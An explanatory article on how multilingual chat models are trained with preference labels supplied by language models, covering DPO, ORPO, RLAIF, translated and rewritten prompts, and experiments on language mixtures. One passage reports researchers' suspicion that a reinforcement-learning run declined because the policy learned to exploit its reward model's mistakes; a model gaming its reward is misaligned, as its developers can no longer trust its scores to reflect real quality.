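# Machine-generated preference labels for multilingual chat models

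## What a preference label is and why models supply them

A preference label records that one response to a prompt is better than another, or ranks several responses. Developers use these labels to train chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT. The model first learns to continue text by training on a large body of writing. Developers then usually give it example answers to imitate, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Preference labels come next, and they teach the model which of several passable answers people prefer. Companies and volunteers have gathered many such labels from people in English but few in most other languages, so developers now use language models to write or translate the prompts, produce the responses and supply the labels.

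Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Suppose a user asks in Swahili, "Mji mkuu wa Kenya ni upi?" (What is the capital of Kenya?). One response is "Mji mkuu wa Kenya ni Nairobi." Another is "The capital of Kenya is Nairobi." Both are correct, but the second is in the wrong language, so the Swahili response is chosen and the English one is rejected. The pair doesn't include the reason for this choice, which the model can learn only from many pairs of the same kind.

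### How preference pairs train a chat model

The older route from pairs to a chat model runs through a reward model, a model that learns from preference pairs to give each response a numerical score. The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 on which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build their method. In compact form it reads:

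$$P(\text{first response preferred to second}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt; in the formulas below, $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The chance that a labeller prefers the first response depends only on the difference $r_1 - r_2$. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. Adding the same amount to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score has no meaning on its own.

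To fit the scores, developers minimize a loss, a number that measures how badly the reward model's scores match the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The symbol $y_w$ stands for the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the loser), and training averages the loss over all pairs. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one, and it grows as the order reverses. For example, the loss is 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1 and 1.31 when it trails by 1.

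Once the reward model is trained, it scores responses during reinforcement learning. The chat model being trained, called the policy, writes the responses, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it was trained on.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, removes the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any scoring function there is a best policy under the penalty just described, and solving that relation for the score gives

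$$r(x,y) = \beta \, g(y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that this best policy writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, $q(y)$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model (usually the policy before preference training), $g(y)$ is the response's gain in probability over the reference model on a logarithmic scale, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting, and $Z(x)$ is a quantity that depends on the prompt alone. $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of the best policy, so that $p(y)$ is now its probability for the response, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

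$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \, [\, g(y_w) - g(y_l) \,]\big)$$

The formula compares how much more likely the chosen response has become since training began with how much more likely the rejected response has become, and it penalizes the policy unless the chosen response has gained more. The update is larger the more the policy's current ordering of the pair disagrees with the label. If the label is wrong and the policy's ordering is right, the formula therefore counts that ordering as an error and gives the pair a large weight.

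The DPO loss also constrains only the gap between the two responses' probabilities. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that in practice both probabilities often fall, with that of the rejected response falling further.

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) starts from a different observation. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model on the chosen responses of a preference dataset and nothing else, and found that the rejected responses grew more likely too. Imitation taught the model the general manner of the dialogues, which chosen and rejected responses share. Their remedy keeps the imitation and adds a mild penalty for the rejected response:

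$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \cdot \left[-\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \text{odds}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 - P(y \mid x)}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the added term, between 0.1 and 0.25 in the larger models that Hong and colleagues trained. $P(y \mid x)$ is the policy's probability for the response. They average it over the response's tokens (words or pieces of words) on a logarithmic scale, so that length alone does not make a response improbable. The odds are the probability of writing the response divided by the probability of not writing it. If $P$ is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.2 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.25, the odds ratio is 4, and the added term is 0.22.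 The loss trains the model to imitate the chosen response and adds a penalty that shrinks as the odds of the chosen response rise relative to those of the rejected one. ORPO needs no reference model and no separate round of fine-tuning beforehand.

Lambert judges that the choice among such algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data, which include the labels. None of the formulas above has a term for who supplied the labels, so a developer can replace a person with a model and leave the rest of the training unchanged.

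### From human labels to model labels

At first the labels came from people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors were hired to rank responses for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors were trained and worked from the same instructions, and they agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons. More than 96 percent of the data was in English.

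Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic replaced part of this labour with a language model. In *Constitutional AI*, they showed the model two responses to a prompt designed to draw out harmful behaviour and asked which one better followed a written principle from a list of roughly ten. The model's answers became the harmlessness labels. People still supplied the helpfulness labels, and the researchers trained one reward model on both sets. The paper named the approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a term that now covers training on preference labels or scores from a model in general.

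*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, compared human and model labels across tasks. The team trained one policy on human labels and another on labels from Google's PaLM 2 model, then asked people to judge the results. For summaries of Reddit posts, evaluators preferred the policy trained on model labels to a fine-tuned baseline 71 percent of the time, and the policy trained on human labels 73 percent of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63 and 64 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant, and evaluators liked the two policies equally when they compared them directly. In the harmlessness test, people rated 88 percent of responses harmless from the policy trained on model labels, compared with 76 percent from the one trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that model labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human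 labelling. Combining the two kinds of label did not improve on human labels alone.

Public datasets followed. For *UltraFeedback* (2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 rated four responses to each prompt. A reward model trained only on those ratings predicted human preferences better than the open-source reward models of the time, by more than 6.3 percent in average accuracy. Nectar, from the same year, collected responses from seven models to human-written prompts and had GPT-4 rank each set once. Devine later followed the same plan in *Are You Sure?* (2024) to build Mitsu, a dataset with prompts in 62 languages. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods now use labels from models, though the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

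The evidence that model labels can replace human ones is good, but it comes from English. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a survey, describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers a response with the probability that a model does. The result depends on how closely the two match, and a match in English summaries does not establish one in Swahili conversation. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. Noise partly cancels over many pairs, but a bias pushes every pair the same way, so if a labelling model favoured stilted Swahili, adding more of its labels would reinforce that preference in the chat model.

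### LLM judges and reward models

Two kinds of model can do the labelling. An LLM judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to score, compare or rank responses. Lee and colleagues gave their judge a task description, the text and two candidate responses, then read the probabilities it assigned to the answers "1" and "2". They ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because the judge's choice depended partly on which response came first. A developer can change a judge's criteria by rewriting the instructions, and can ask it to explain its choices.

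A reward model usually takes no such instructions. It assigns a numerical score to one response to a prompt, using criteria learned from its training pairs. To label a new dataset with a reward model, a developer scores every response and pairs a high-scoring one with a low-scoring one. People or another model must already have labelled the pairs used to train the reward model. If those pairs are mostly in English, the reward model applies judgements learned from English to every other language it scores.

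The roles of reward models and LLM judges overlap. Reward models began as a component of reinforcement learning and now also label datasets, while an LLM judge can replace the reward model during training. Lee and colleagues had a judge rate each new response from 1 to 10 as the policy learned. For summaries, evaluators preferred the resulting policy's output to the fine-tuned baseline's 74 percent of the time.

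### Why human labels are scarcer outside English

The most obvious reason is cost. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and the price of one from a leading model at under a cent. Ten thousand labels in each of 60 languages would cost at least $600,000 from people and less than $6,000 from a model. To use human labels, a developer would also have to recruit, instruct and check a separate workforce for each language, and some of those languages have few speakers who do this work. Lambert also says that labelling companies are short of capacity and serve large or prestigious customers first, and an order for labels in a language such as Yoruba is unlikely to be large.

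Volunteers have not closed the gap. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), the best-known attempt, reports 161,443 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 volunteers. By Devine's count, over 70 percent of the conversations are in English or Spanish, so the other 33 languages average under 1 percent each. English led because the project grew out of an English-speaking community of programmers, and Spanish came second because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning publicized it. The amount of data in a language depended much more on who had heard of the project than on how many people speak that language.

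The volunteers were also a narrow group. Kilcher and colleagues report a survey in which 89.1 percent of respondents were men and the median age was 26, though it had only 270 replies and mostly reached active members. A few heavy contributors produced much of the data. In a language with few volunteers, the recorded "human preference" may be the taste of two or three people.

### What models supply, and in what order

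A model may supply any combination of the prompt, the responses and the label. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides preference datasets along these lines, and its examples include Magpie-DPO, in which models supply all three. Calling a dataset "synthetic" is therefore unclear unless the writer specifies which parts the word refers to.

| Dataset | Prompts | Responses | Labels | Described by |
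|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant Conversations | Volunteers | Volunteers | Volunteers | Kilcher and colleagues |
| InstructGPT comparisons | Customers and contractors | Models | Contractors | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Nectar | People | Seven models | LLM judge | Devine |
| Magpie-DPO | Model | Model | Reward model | He and colleagues |

Multilingual datasets also vary in who supplied the labels. People labelled model responses for HelpSteer3-Preference, whereas ChatGPT did the ranking for Okapi. Published descriptions can be imprecise about which parts of a dataset came from people. According to He and colleagues, Anthropic's early preference data relied on human labour for every component, but Bai and colleagues, who used those data, say that a model wrote the responses. Whether people or a model wrote the responses can affect training. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that their reward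 models helped less than InstructGPT's partly because they were trained on rankings of human-written messages and then had to score text from a model.

The making of a multilingual dataset with machine labels usually runs in this order:

1. The developer chooses the languages and collects, writes or translates prompts in each.
2. One or more generators, the models that write the candidate responses, answer every prompt.
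3. The developer chooses a labelling model and, if it is an LLM judge, writes its instructions.
4. The labelling model scores, compares or ranks the responses to each prompt.
5. The developer discards unreliable labels and turns the remaining scores or rankings into preference pairs.
6. Speakers of the languages check a sample of the pairs.
7. The developer trains the policy on the pairs, with DPO, ORPO or a reward model and reinforcement learning.
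8. People or LLM judges compare the trained policy's responses with those of other models in each language.

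## Choosing the languages and the prompts

The prompts limit what a model can learn from a preference dataset. The labelling model compares only answers to those prompts, so a dataset with no questions about Kenyan land law holds no preferences about how to answer them. For languages other than English, developers collect prompts from people who use chat models, translate English prompts, or have a model rewrite translated prompts for speakers of the target language. The method affects what the prompts are about, whose daily life they reflect and how natural they sound.

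### Prompts from real users

Devine (2024), in *Tagengo*, assembled prompts that people had typed to chat models in 74 languages. They came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 models on demonstration websites. Most of the million did not survive the cleaning:

| Step | Prompts left |
|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 |
| Remove prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool flags | 964,464 |
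| Remove unknown and fictional languages | 936,468 |
| Remove prompts with anonymized names | 753,731 |
| Remove prompts that mention particular chat models | 735,390 |
| Remove prompts whose language is uncertain | 556,368 |
| Remove exchanges of more than 512 tokens | 513,011 |
| Keep at most 25,000 prompts per language | 157,873 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 78,057 |
| Remove prompts that GPT-4 did not answer in full | 76,338 |

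The cap of 25,000 affected only English, which had 380,138 prompts at that point, while Chinese, the next largest, had 21,057. The cap reduced English's share of the collection from 74 percent to 16 percent.

Some of the filters remove more than they need to. LMSYS-Chat-1M replaces personal names with placeholders such as NAME1, so Devine dropped every prompt that contained the letters "name", in upper or lower case. This also removed prompts containing "Vietnamese" or the Portuguese "funcionamento" (functioning). The language check probably removed many prompts that mix two languages, which bilingual people often write. Because of the moderation filter, red-teaming prompts, which testers write to provoke harmful answers, have to come from elsewhere.

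The remaining prompts cover things people wanted to know, and they have no translationese, the traces of a source language that make a translation read unlike a native speaker's writing. But they came from visitors to a website for trying out language models, and Tagengo has no prompts in any Niger-Congo language, a family that includes Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. Devine suggests that too few speakers of low-resource languages, those with little text or training data, may use such sites, or that they may be unable to talk to a chatbot in their own language, not know that they can, or not want to. The gap can also sustain itself, because someone who gets poor answers in Yoruba has a reason to switch to English, and then leaves no Yoruba prompt to collect.

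### Translated prompts

Translation, still the usual method, fills such gaps cheaply and gives every language the same questions. *CAPO* (2025), a paper on multilingual preference training, notes that most earlier approaches created their data by translation and often carried over artifacts and biases from the source language. The topics also remain those of English speakers. Few Swahili speakers, for example, would ask about American college applications, however well the question is translated.

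Translation can also break the task itself. Sant, Luque and Escolano (2026), in *EUROALPACA*, examined 51,760 English training examples, each with an instruction, an answer and sometimes input text. They used Google's Gemma 4 model to sort the examples by how translation would affect them. The model classified 54.0 percent as fully translatable, 24.6 percent as containing a part that must stay unchanged, such as program code or a fixed set of labels, and 21.4 percent as needing a new example in the target language. For instance, if the instruction is to correct a sentence's grammar, a translator may fix the mistake and leave nothing to correct. Translation also rarely preserves rhymes or exact word counts.

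Training on directly translated examples can make a model worse at following instructions. Sant and colleagues fine-tuned four small models separately in 50 European languages and regional varieties, then tested them on instructions that a program can check, such as length limits. Average accuracy was 30.9 percent before fine-tuning, 21.7 percent after training on directly translated examples, and 34.9 percent after training on examples that the team had repaired or rebuilt. Direct translation also improved the models' scores for word overlap with reference answers, so a developer who measured only overlap would have missed the drop in accuracy.

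These experiments used imitation training on translated prompts and answers, so they don't isolate the harm done by translated prompts. One comparison suggests the answers matter. Bactrian-X, an older dataset, combines translated prompts with answers that a model wrote directly in the target language. In the 20 languages shared by both datasets, models trained on Bactrian-X followed 40.1 percent of the checkable instructions, against 38.5 percent for models trained on the repaired data. A broken prompt causes a different problem in preference data, where the labelling model has to choose between two corrections of a sentence that contains no error. The dataset will record its choice as an ordinary preference, even though the choice is close to arbitrary.

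### Prompts rewritten for the target language

In *The Art of Asking*, Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the scale of translation while reducing its faults. They translated 10,000 real English prompts into each of 12 European languages, then had Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model rewrite the results in up to two stages. The first stage made the wording more natural. The second either adapted the content to the local culture or made the task harder.

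They illustrate this with a German prompt about side dishes for Thanksgiving. The naturalness rewrite replaces the English word with "Erntedankfest", the German harvest festival, and the response then lists German dishes instead of American ones. The cultural rewrite changes the occasion to Christmas in Germany. The difficulty rewrite adds a request for a shopping list.

The team then fine-tuned the same seven-billion-parameter model on each version of the data, for which Gemma 3 also wrote the answers. The table's first two columns give accuracy on questions from local exams and on school mathematics. The last two give the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 preferred the model's response over the response from the model trained on plain translations.

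| Prompts used in training | Local exams | Mathematics | Win rate, hard chat prompts | Win rate, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated only | 47.0 | 56.2 | – | – |
| More natural | 46.9 | 56.5 | 57.7 | 63.8 |
| Culturally adapted | 50.8 | 66.0 | 65.7 | 66.1 |
| Harder | 51.2 | 65.1 | 61.8 | 64.6 |
| Half adapted, half harder | 51.8 | 67.3 | 67.7 | 66.9 |

Improving only the wording of the prompts helped open-ended writing but did almost nothing for exams or mathematics, while changing their content helped everywhere. On a separate test of general knowledge, cultural adaptation added 7 points on culturally sensitive questions and 2 on the rest, as one would hope. The gain of almost 10 points in mathematics is harder to connect with culture, so some of the benefit may come from another property of the rewritten prompts. The harder prompts also led to responses more than twice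 as long, which gave the model more text to learn from.

The evidence is thinner for smaller languages. For Basque and Welsh, the naturalness rewrite gave worse mathematics results than plain translation. Mora and colleagues could arrange human comparisons in only two languages, both with plenty of data, and the evaluators preferred the model trained on the half-and-half mixture. Most of the chat and writing test prompts were translated from English. Mora and colleagues also warn that LLM judges may have learned a bias toward translationese.

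Using a model to adapt prompts to a culture also means guessing what people in that culture ask about. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 4,885 training examples in 14 languages, with preference labels from native speakers. Of the prompts about regional knowledge, 13.1 percent were in a language not local to the region. Germans sometimes ask about Thanksgiving, for example, and a model that always rewrites such questions to be about Germany removes that kind of prompt.

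### Why a count of languages misleads

The number of languages in a dataset is a poor guide to how much each one contributes. Mitsu's prompts cover 62 languages and all come from Tagengo. To limit costs, Devine took up to 100 prompts per language, and all of them where Tagengo had fewer. Each prompt needed responses from seven models and then five rankings by GPT-4. Using all of Tagengo would have required more than 530,000 responses and 380,000 rankings.

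The cap left 2,996 prompts. Devine discarded those for which any of the seven models failed to finish its response within 2,048 tokens, which left 2,762, and then those for which a ranking failed or was unreadable, which left 2,714. English lost 3 of its 100 prompts, and the other languages together lost nearly 10 percent. Here is how the survivors are distributed:

| Prompts in the language | Number of languages | Prompts in total | Share of dataset |
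|---|---|---|---|
| 54 to 97 | 29 | 2,511 | 92.5% |
| 18 to 24 | 2 | 42 | 1.5% |
| 2 to 15 | 20 | 150 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 0.4% |

Half of the 62 languages have 15 prompts or fewer, and together they supply 6 percent of the data. Urdu, Marathi, Amharic and Uzbek have one prompt each. Hindi, with hundreds of millions of speakers, has 18, while Danish, with about six million, has 62. A cap prevents the languages with the most prompts from dominating the data, but it can't add prompts where there are few. The later filter for consistent rankings removes some of the single-prompt languages.

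A fairer summary is the chance that two prompts drawn at random are in the same language. For Mitsu it is about 1 in 33, as it would be for a dataset split equally among 33 languages. Even this measure gives too much weight to a language with one prompt, because a single preference pair is almost no evidence of what its speakers prefer. Devine's chat test of the trained models covered Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese and Russian, each of which has at least 90 prompts in the dataset. The test provides no evidence about chat in the dataset's other 56 languages.

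### An experiment with 1, 5 and 23 languages

In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024), Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Cohere, tested how the choice of languages affects preference training, using a design that later work builds on. They had noticed that the models from Okapi, an earlier project that relied on translated preference data, did worse than newer multilingual models with no preference training, and they suspected that the translations were the cause.

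The team began with about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT, and translated them into 22 other languages with NLLB, an open translation model from Meta. Two Cohere models then wrote the responses. Command, which works mainly in English, answered the English prompt, and the team machine-translated its answer. Command R+, which Cohere trained for multilingual use, answered directly in the target language. A Cohere reward model scored both responses to decide which to label as chosen, and it ranked the translated one lower 91 percent of the time. The team intended this because it wanted pairs that would steer the policy away from translationese.

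The policy was Aya 23 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters that Cohere had fine-tuned in 23 languages but not trained on preferences. Dang and colleagues compared four mixtures of data:

- English only, with 50,000 prompts
- English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese, with 10,000 prompts each
- all 23 languages, with about 2,200 prompts each (50,000 in total)
- all 23 languages, with 10,000 prompts each (230,000 in total)

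They trained on each mixture with DPO and with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, RLOO takes the reward model's scores for $k$ new responses from the policy and gives each response an advantage:

$$A_i = R(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(x,y_j)$$

$R(x,y_i)$ is the reward for response $y_i$ to prompt $x$, and the second term is the average reward of the other responses. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Dang and colleagues used two responses per prompt. If the rewards are 1.4 and 0.9, the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5.

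The team evaluated each trained model by using GPT-4 Turbo to compare it with the original Aya 23 on 200 open-ended prompts per language. Ties were allowed, so a model can win less than half the time and still win more often than it loses. The table therefore gives the percentage of wins, the percentage of losses and the difference between them. "Unseen" languages are those absent from that run's preference data.

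| Method | Training data | All 23 languages | English | Unseen languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | English, 50K | 43.3 / 40.6 / +2.7 | 52.0 / 33.5 / +18.5 | 42.9 / 40.9 / +2.0 |
| DPO | 5 languages, 50K | 43.8 / 39.1 / +4.7 | 50.5 / 28.5 / +22.0 | 43.3 / 39.5 / +3.8 |
| DPO | 23 languages, 50K | 47.0 / 37.1 / +9.9 | 44.5 / 36.5 / +8.0 | – |
| DPO | 23 languages, 230K | 50.2 / 39.0 / +11.2 | 57.5 / 31.0 / +26.5 | – |
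| RLOO | English, 50K | 46.4 / 38.9 / +7.5 | 47.5 / 38.5 / +9.0 | 46.3 / 39.3 / +7.3 |
| RLOO | 5 languages, 50K | 54.4 / 35.8 / +18.6 | 55.5 / 30.5 / +25.0 | 54.9 / 35.5 / +19.4 |
| RLOO | 23 languages, 50K | 54.0 / 38.0 / +16.0 | 53.0 / 37.0 / +16.0 | – |
| RLOO | 23 languages, 230K | 53.4 / 37.0 / +16.4 | 53.0 / 35.0 / +18.0 | – |

(The published figures for RLOO on unseen languages after English training don't quite subtract.)

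Under RLOO, training on five languages instead of one raised the margin over the original model from 7.5 to 18.6 points with the same number of prompts. The margin rose just as much in the 18 languages left out of the five-language run. Training on 23 languages brought no further gain on these prompts, but it did help with summaries of news articles in 15 languages, where RLOO's margin was 22.2 points with English data, 34.9 with five languages and 45.4 with 23. DPO's gains were smaller and more gradual, and its best results came from the largest mixture.

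RLOO also beat DPO on average when GPT-4 Turbo compared their outputs directly, by 4.0 points after training on English data and by 12.6 after training on five languages. The exception was English after English-only training, where DPO led by 9.0 points. Neither method changed the score much on a multilingual knowledge test, where the original model scored 48.2 percent, the DPO model 48.5 and the RLOO model 48.0.

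The results varied by language. The largest DPO run won more often than it lost in every language except Spanish, where its loss rate was 10.5 points higher than its win rate. The largest RLOO run won more often than it lost in all 23 languages, by 7.0 points in French and 36.0 in Hindi. It also beat Meta's Llama 3 8B in 72.4 percent of comparisons across all languages, but in English it won only 37.5 percent and lost 59.0 percent.

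That RLOO run was the only one that got worse as training went on. It declined sharply after half a pass through the data, while every other run was at its best after two passes. The table shows its best point. Dang and colleagues suspect that the policy had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and that more languages and prompts gave it more mistakes to find. The length of training alone may explain the decline. Half a pass through 230,000 prompts is 115,000 prompts, slightly more than the 100,000 that the smaller runs processed in total, so those runs may have stopped before they could decline too.

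### How far to trust the results

No person judged any of these responses. A reward model supplied the labels and an LLM judge, GPT-4, measured the outcome, so a preference shared by both would look like an improvement. Dang and colleagues deliberately used different models for the two roles and report that they agreed on 87.3 percent of comparisons, from 84.4 percent in Turkish to 91.0 percent in Portuguese. Much of that agreement could come from a shared preference for Command R+, because it was measured on responses from Command and Command R+, the same two models that wrote the training pairs. If the reward model and GPT-4 each favoured Command R+ 91 percent of the time and their choices were otherwise independent, they would still agree on about 84 percent of pairs (0.91² + 0.09²). The experiment did not measure how often either of them agrees with Turkish speakers.

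The pairs also combine two differences, since the response that usually loses is a translation and comes from the model that is weaker in most of these languages. The 91 percent could reflect a preference against translationese, a preference for Command R+'s answers, or both. A cleaner test would compare a native and a translated response from the same model.

This matters most for DPO. In English neither response is a translation, so the English-only pairs contrast two models, while pairs in the other 22 languages also contrast a translation with native text. Adding languages therefore also changed what the model could learn from the pairs. RLOO avoids this problem because it takes only the prompts from the dataset, and the policy generates its own responses. Its large gain from five languages can't come from the design of the pairs, so it is stronger evidence than the DPO results that varied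 languages help.

The English results are too noisy to support many conclusions. With 200 comparisons, the sampling error on a margin is about 13 points either way. Dang and colleagues conclude that multilingual data helps English under RLOO and that languages interfere with each other under DPO when they share a fixed budget, but chance could produce most of the differences behind those claims. The averages over 23 languages have an error of roughly 3 points, perhaps more because every language uses translations of the same prompts. The jump from 7.5 to 18.6 is much larger than that error, but the gap between five languages and 23 is not.

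"Unseen" here also means only that a language was left out of the preference data. Aya 23 had already learned all 23 languages in pretraining and fine-tuning, so the experiment shows that preferences can carry over between languages a model has already learned. The test set excludes questions with cultural or geographic references, so it can't show whether preferences about local matters carry over too.

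### How many languages are enough

More recent experiments vary the number of languages with better controls, but they use imitation training or reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks instead of preference pairs. *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) reports 220 fine-tuning experiments on mathematics and on calls to software tools, with one to ten languages and the same number of examples in each. Adding one language to English improved results in English in 75 percent of cases. With more languages, results kept improving in low-resource languages and levelled off in high-resource ones. Only the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, got worse with many languages, and only at calling tools.

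They also asked whether variety can replace data in the target language. For high-resource languages such as Spanish and Japanese, training their two largest models on six or nine other languages always matched or beat training them on English plus the language itself. For low-resource languages, training on nine other languages did as well as direct training in 62.5 percent of cases and worse in the rest. In a statistical model of all the runs, including the test language had about two and a half times the benefit of going from one training language to ten. However, each added language brought its own examples, so the larger mixtures also contained more data. Dang and colleagues held the total amount of data fixed, which is closer to the choice a developer with a set budget faces.

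Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), where they taught a small model to reason in the language of the prompt. They compared models trained on English plus one, two or ten other languages. Accuracy hardly changed, but models trained on more languages reasoned more often in the user's language when that language was not in the reasoning data.

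English may not be the best language to start with. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) reports separate reinforcement learning runs in eleven languages, each tested on all the others. For two of its models, training in Bengali improved performance in Chinese more than training in any other language did. Swahili and Telugu gained more from their own data and less from data in other languages.

Developers often have to work with evidence like an earlier result from Devine. A model trained on all of Tagengo and two smaller datasets scored 6.56 out of 10 on a Japanese chat test, while one trained only on the Japanese portion scored 6.24. The multilingual model was trained on 83,213 examples and the Japanese one on 3,318, so the gain could come from the extra data as easily as from the extra languages.

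For languages the policy already handles well, five to ten varied languages seem to capture much of the benefit, though summarization was a notable exception in Dang and colleagues' experiment. For a language such as Swahili or Telugu, a developer will probably need prompts in the language itself. How many is unknown, but the smallest number Dang and colleagues tried was about 2,200 prompts per language, more than 20 times Mitsu's cap.

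## Generating the responses to be compared

Each prompt needs a better and a worse answer. Developers can ask several models to answer it and have a labelling model choose between the answers, translate an English pair that already has a label, or construct the two answers so that one should be better. The method affects how the two answers differ besides in quality, and the policy can learn any consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses, whether or not the developer intended it.

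### Several generators, one prompt

Suppose a user asks in Spanish how long to hard-boil an egg. One generator answers "Unos diez minutos" (about ten minutes) and another "Unos tres minutos" (about three). The labelling model should choose the first. Using more generators, as in Mitsu, gives the labelling model more responses to choose from.

Developers often generate responses with the largest model available. Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026) tested this practice in *Polyglot Teachers*. They used ten models as "teachers" and trained 240 smaller "student" models to imitate the teachers' answers. Each teacher's score combines the quality of its data (variety, fluency and an LLM judge's rating) with how much the student improved, and a score of zero is average.

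| Language | Best teacher | Its score | Score of Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Gemma 3 27B | 0.15 | −0.96 |
| Czech | Gemma 3 27B | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| German | GPT-4o mini | 1.77 | 1.20 |
| Indonesian | Aya Expanse 32B | 1.15 | 0.18 |
| Japanese | Command A | 0.68 | −0.37 |
| Spanish | Gemma 3 27B | 1.36 | 0.69 |

Gemma 3 27B had the best average, 0.73, followed by Aya Expanse 32B at 0.71. Llama 3.1 70B came ninth at 0.14, behind a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. No teacher was best in every language. Command A led in Japanese but came ninth in Arabic, and GPT-4o mini led in German but came eighth in Arabic. Size did not significantly predict a teacher's score, but measurable properties of its data, such as prompt variety and answer fluency, explained about two thirds of the variation in student performance. A teacher from the student's own model family was among the two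 best for three of the four student models, so it is a reasonable default generator for a language in which nobody has compared the options.

Imitation training treats every answer as a good one, but preference data also needs plausible bad answers. A weak generator may be a good source of those, though the experiment doesn't test this.

In *Multilingual Arbitrage*, Odumakinde, D'souza and colleagues (2024) had already suggested using several generators. They sent each prompt to a pool of models, kept the answer that a reward model scored highest, and trained an eight-billion-parameter student on these answers in seven languages. As judged by GPT-4, the student improved on students trained on a single teacher's answers by 56.5 percent on average, and on the student of the best single teacher by 28.1 percent. (The abstract gives the larger figure as the gain over the best teacher.) Another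 version kept much of the gain with less computation by training a small model to predict from the prompt alone which generator would do best, so that only one had to answer. The single teachers all had between seven and nine billion parameters, so the study shows the value of variety but doesn't show whether one much larger model would have done as well.

The full version has a further advantage for preference data, because the developer has already generated the losing answers and can use them as rejected responses.

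### Translating a labelled English pair

If an English pair contains the question "How many days does a leap year have?", with "366" as the chosen answer and "365" as the rejected one, a developer can translate the pair into Hebrew and keep the label, so no one has to judge anything in Hebrew.

Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues (2026), in *Dicta-LM 3.0*, did this at scale for a family of Hebrew and English models. They sampled 150,000 pairs from the English part of the Tülu 3 preference mixture, a public collection of nearly 300,000 pairs, and translated them into Hebrew with their own 24-billion-parameter base model. For 15 percent of the dataset, they also had their fine-tuned model write a new answer, which GPT-4o compared with the original chosen one. These new answers are on-policy data, meaning they are sampled from the model being trained, and they expose that model's own mistakes.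 The team reports no comparison with a model trained without the translated pairs, so the strong Hebrew results of the finished models don't show how much those pairs contributed.

A preference label stays valid after translation only if the reason for the preference still applies in the new language. Hebrew, for example, has no capital letters. If an English prompt asks for a reply in capitals, "THE SHOP OPENS AT NINE" is better than "The shop opens at nine", but both become the same sentence in Hebrew, so the label no longer means anything. For the earlier fine-tuning stage, Shmidman and colleagues left a dataset with such style rules untranslated. They also removed requests for translation, because the source text and the answer would become identical in Hebrew. They describe no similar filter for the preference data.

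The translator can also fix the mistake that made one response worse, or add a mistake to the better one. Some answers are also correct only in certain countries. If a prompt asks what number to call for an ambulance, an American labeller would prefer a response that gives 911 to one that gives 101. The number in Israel is 101, so after a faithful translation into Hebrew, the label marks the wrong response as better.

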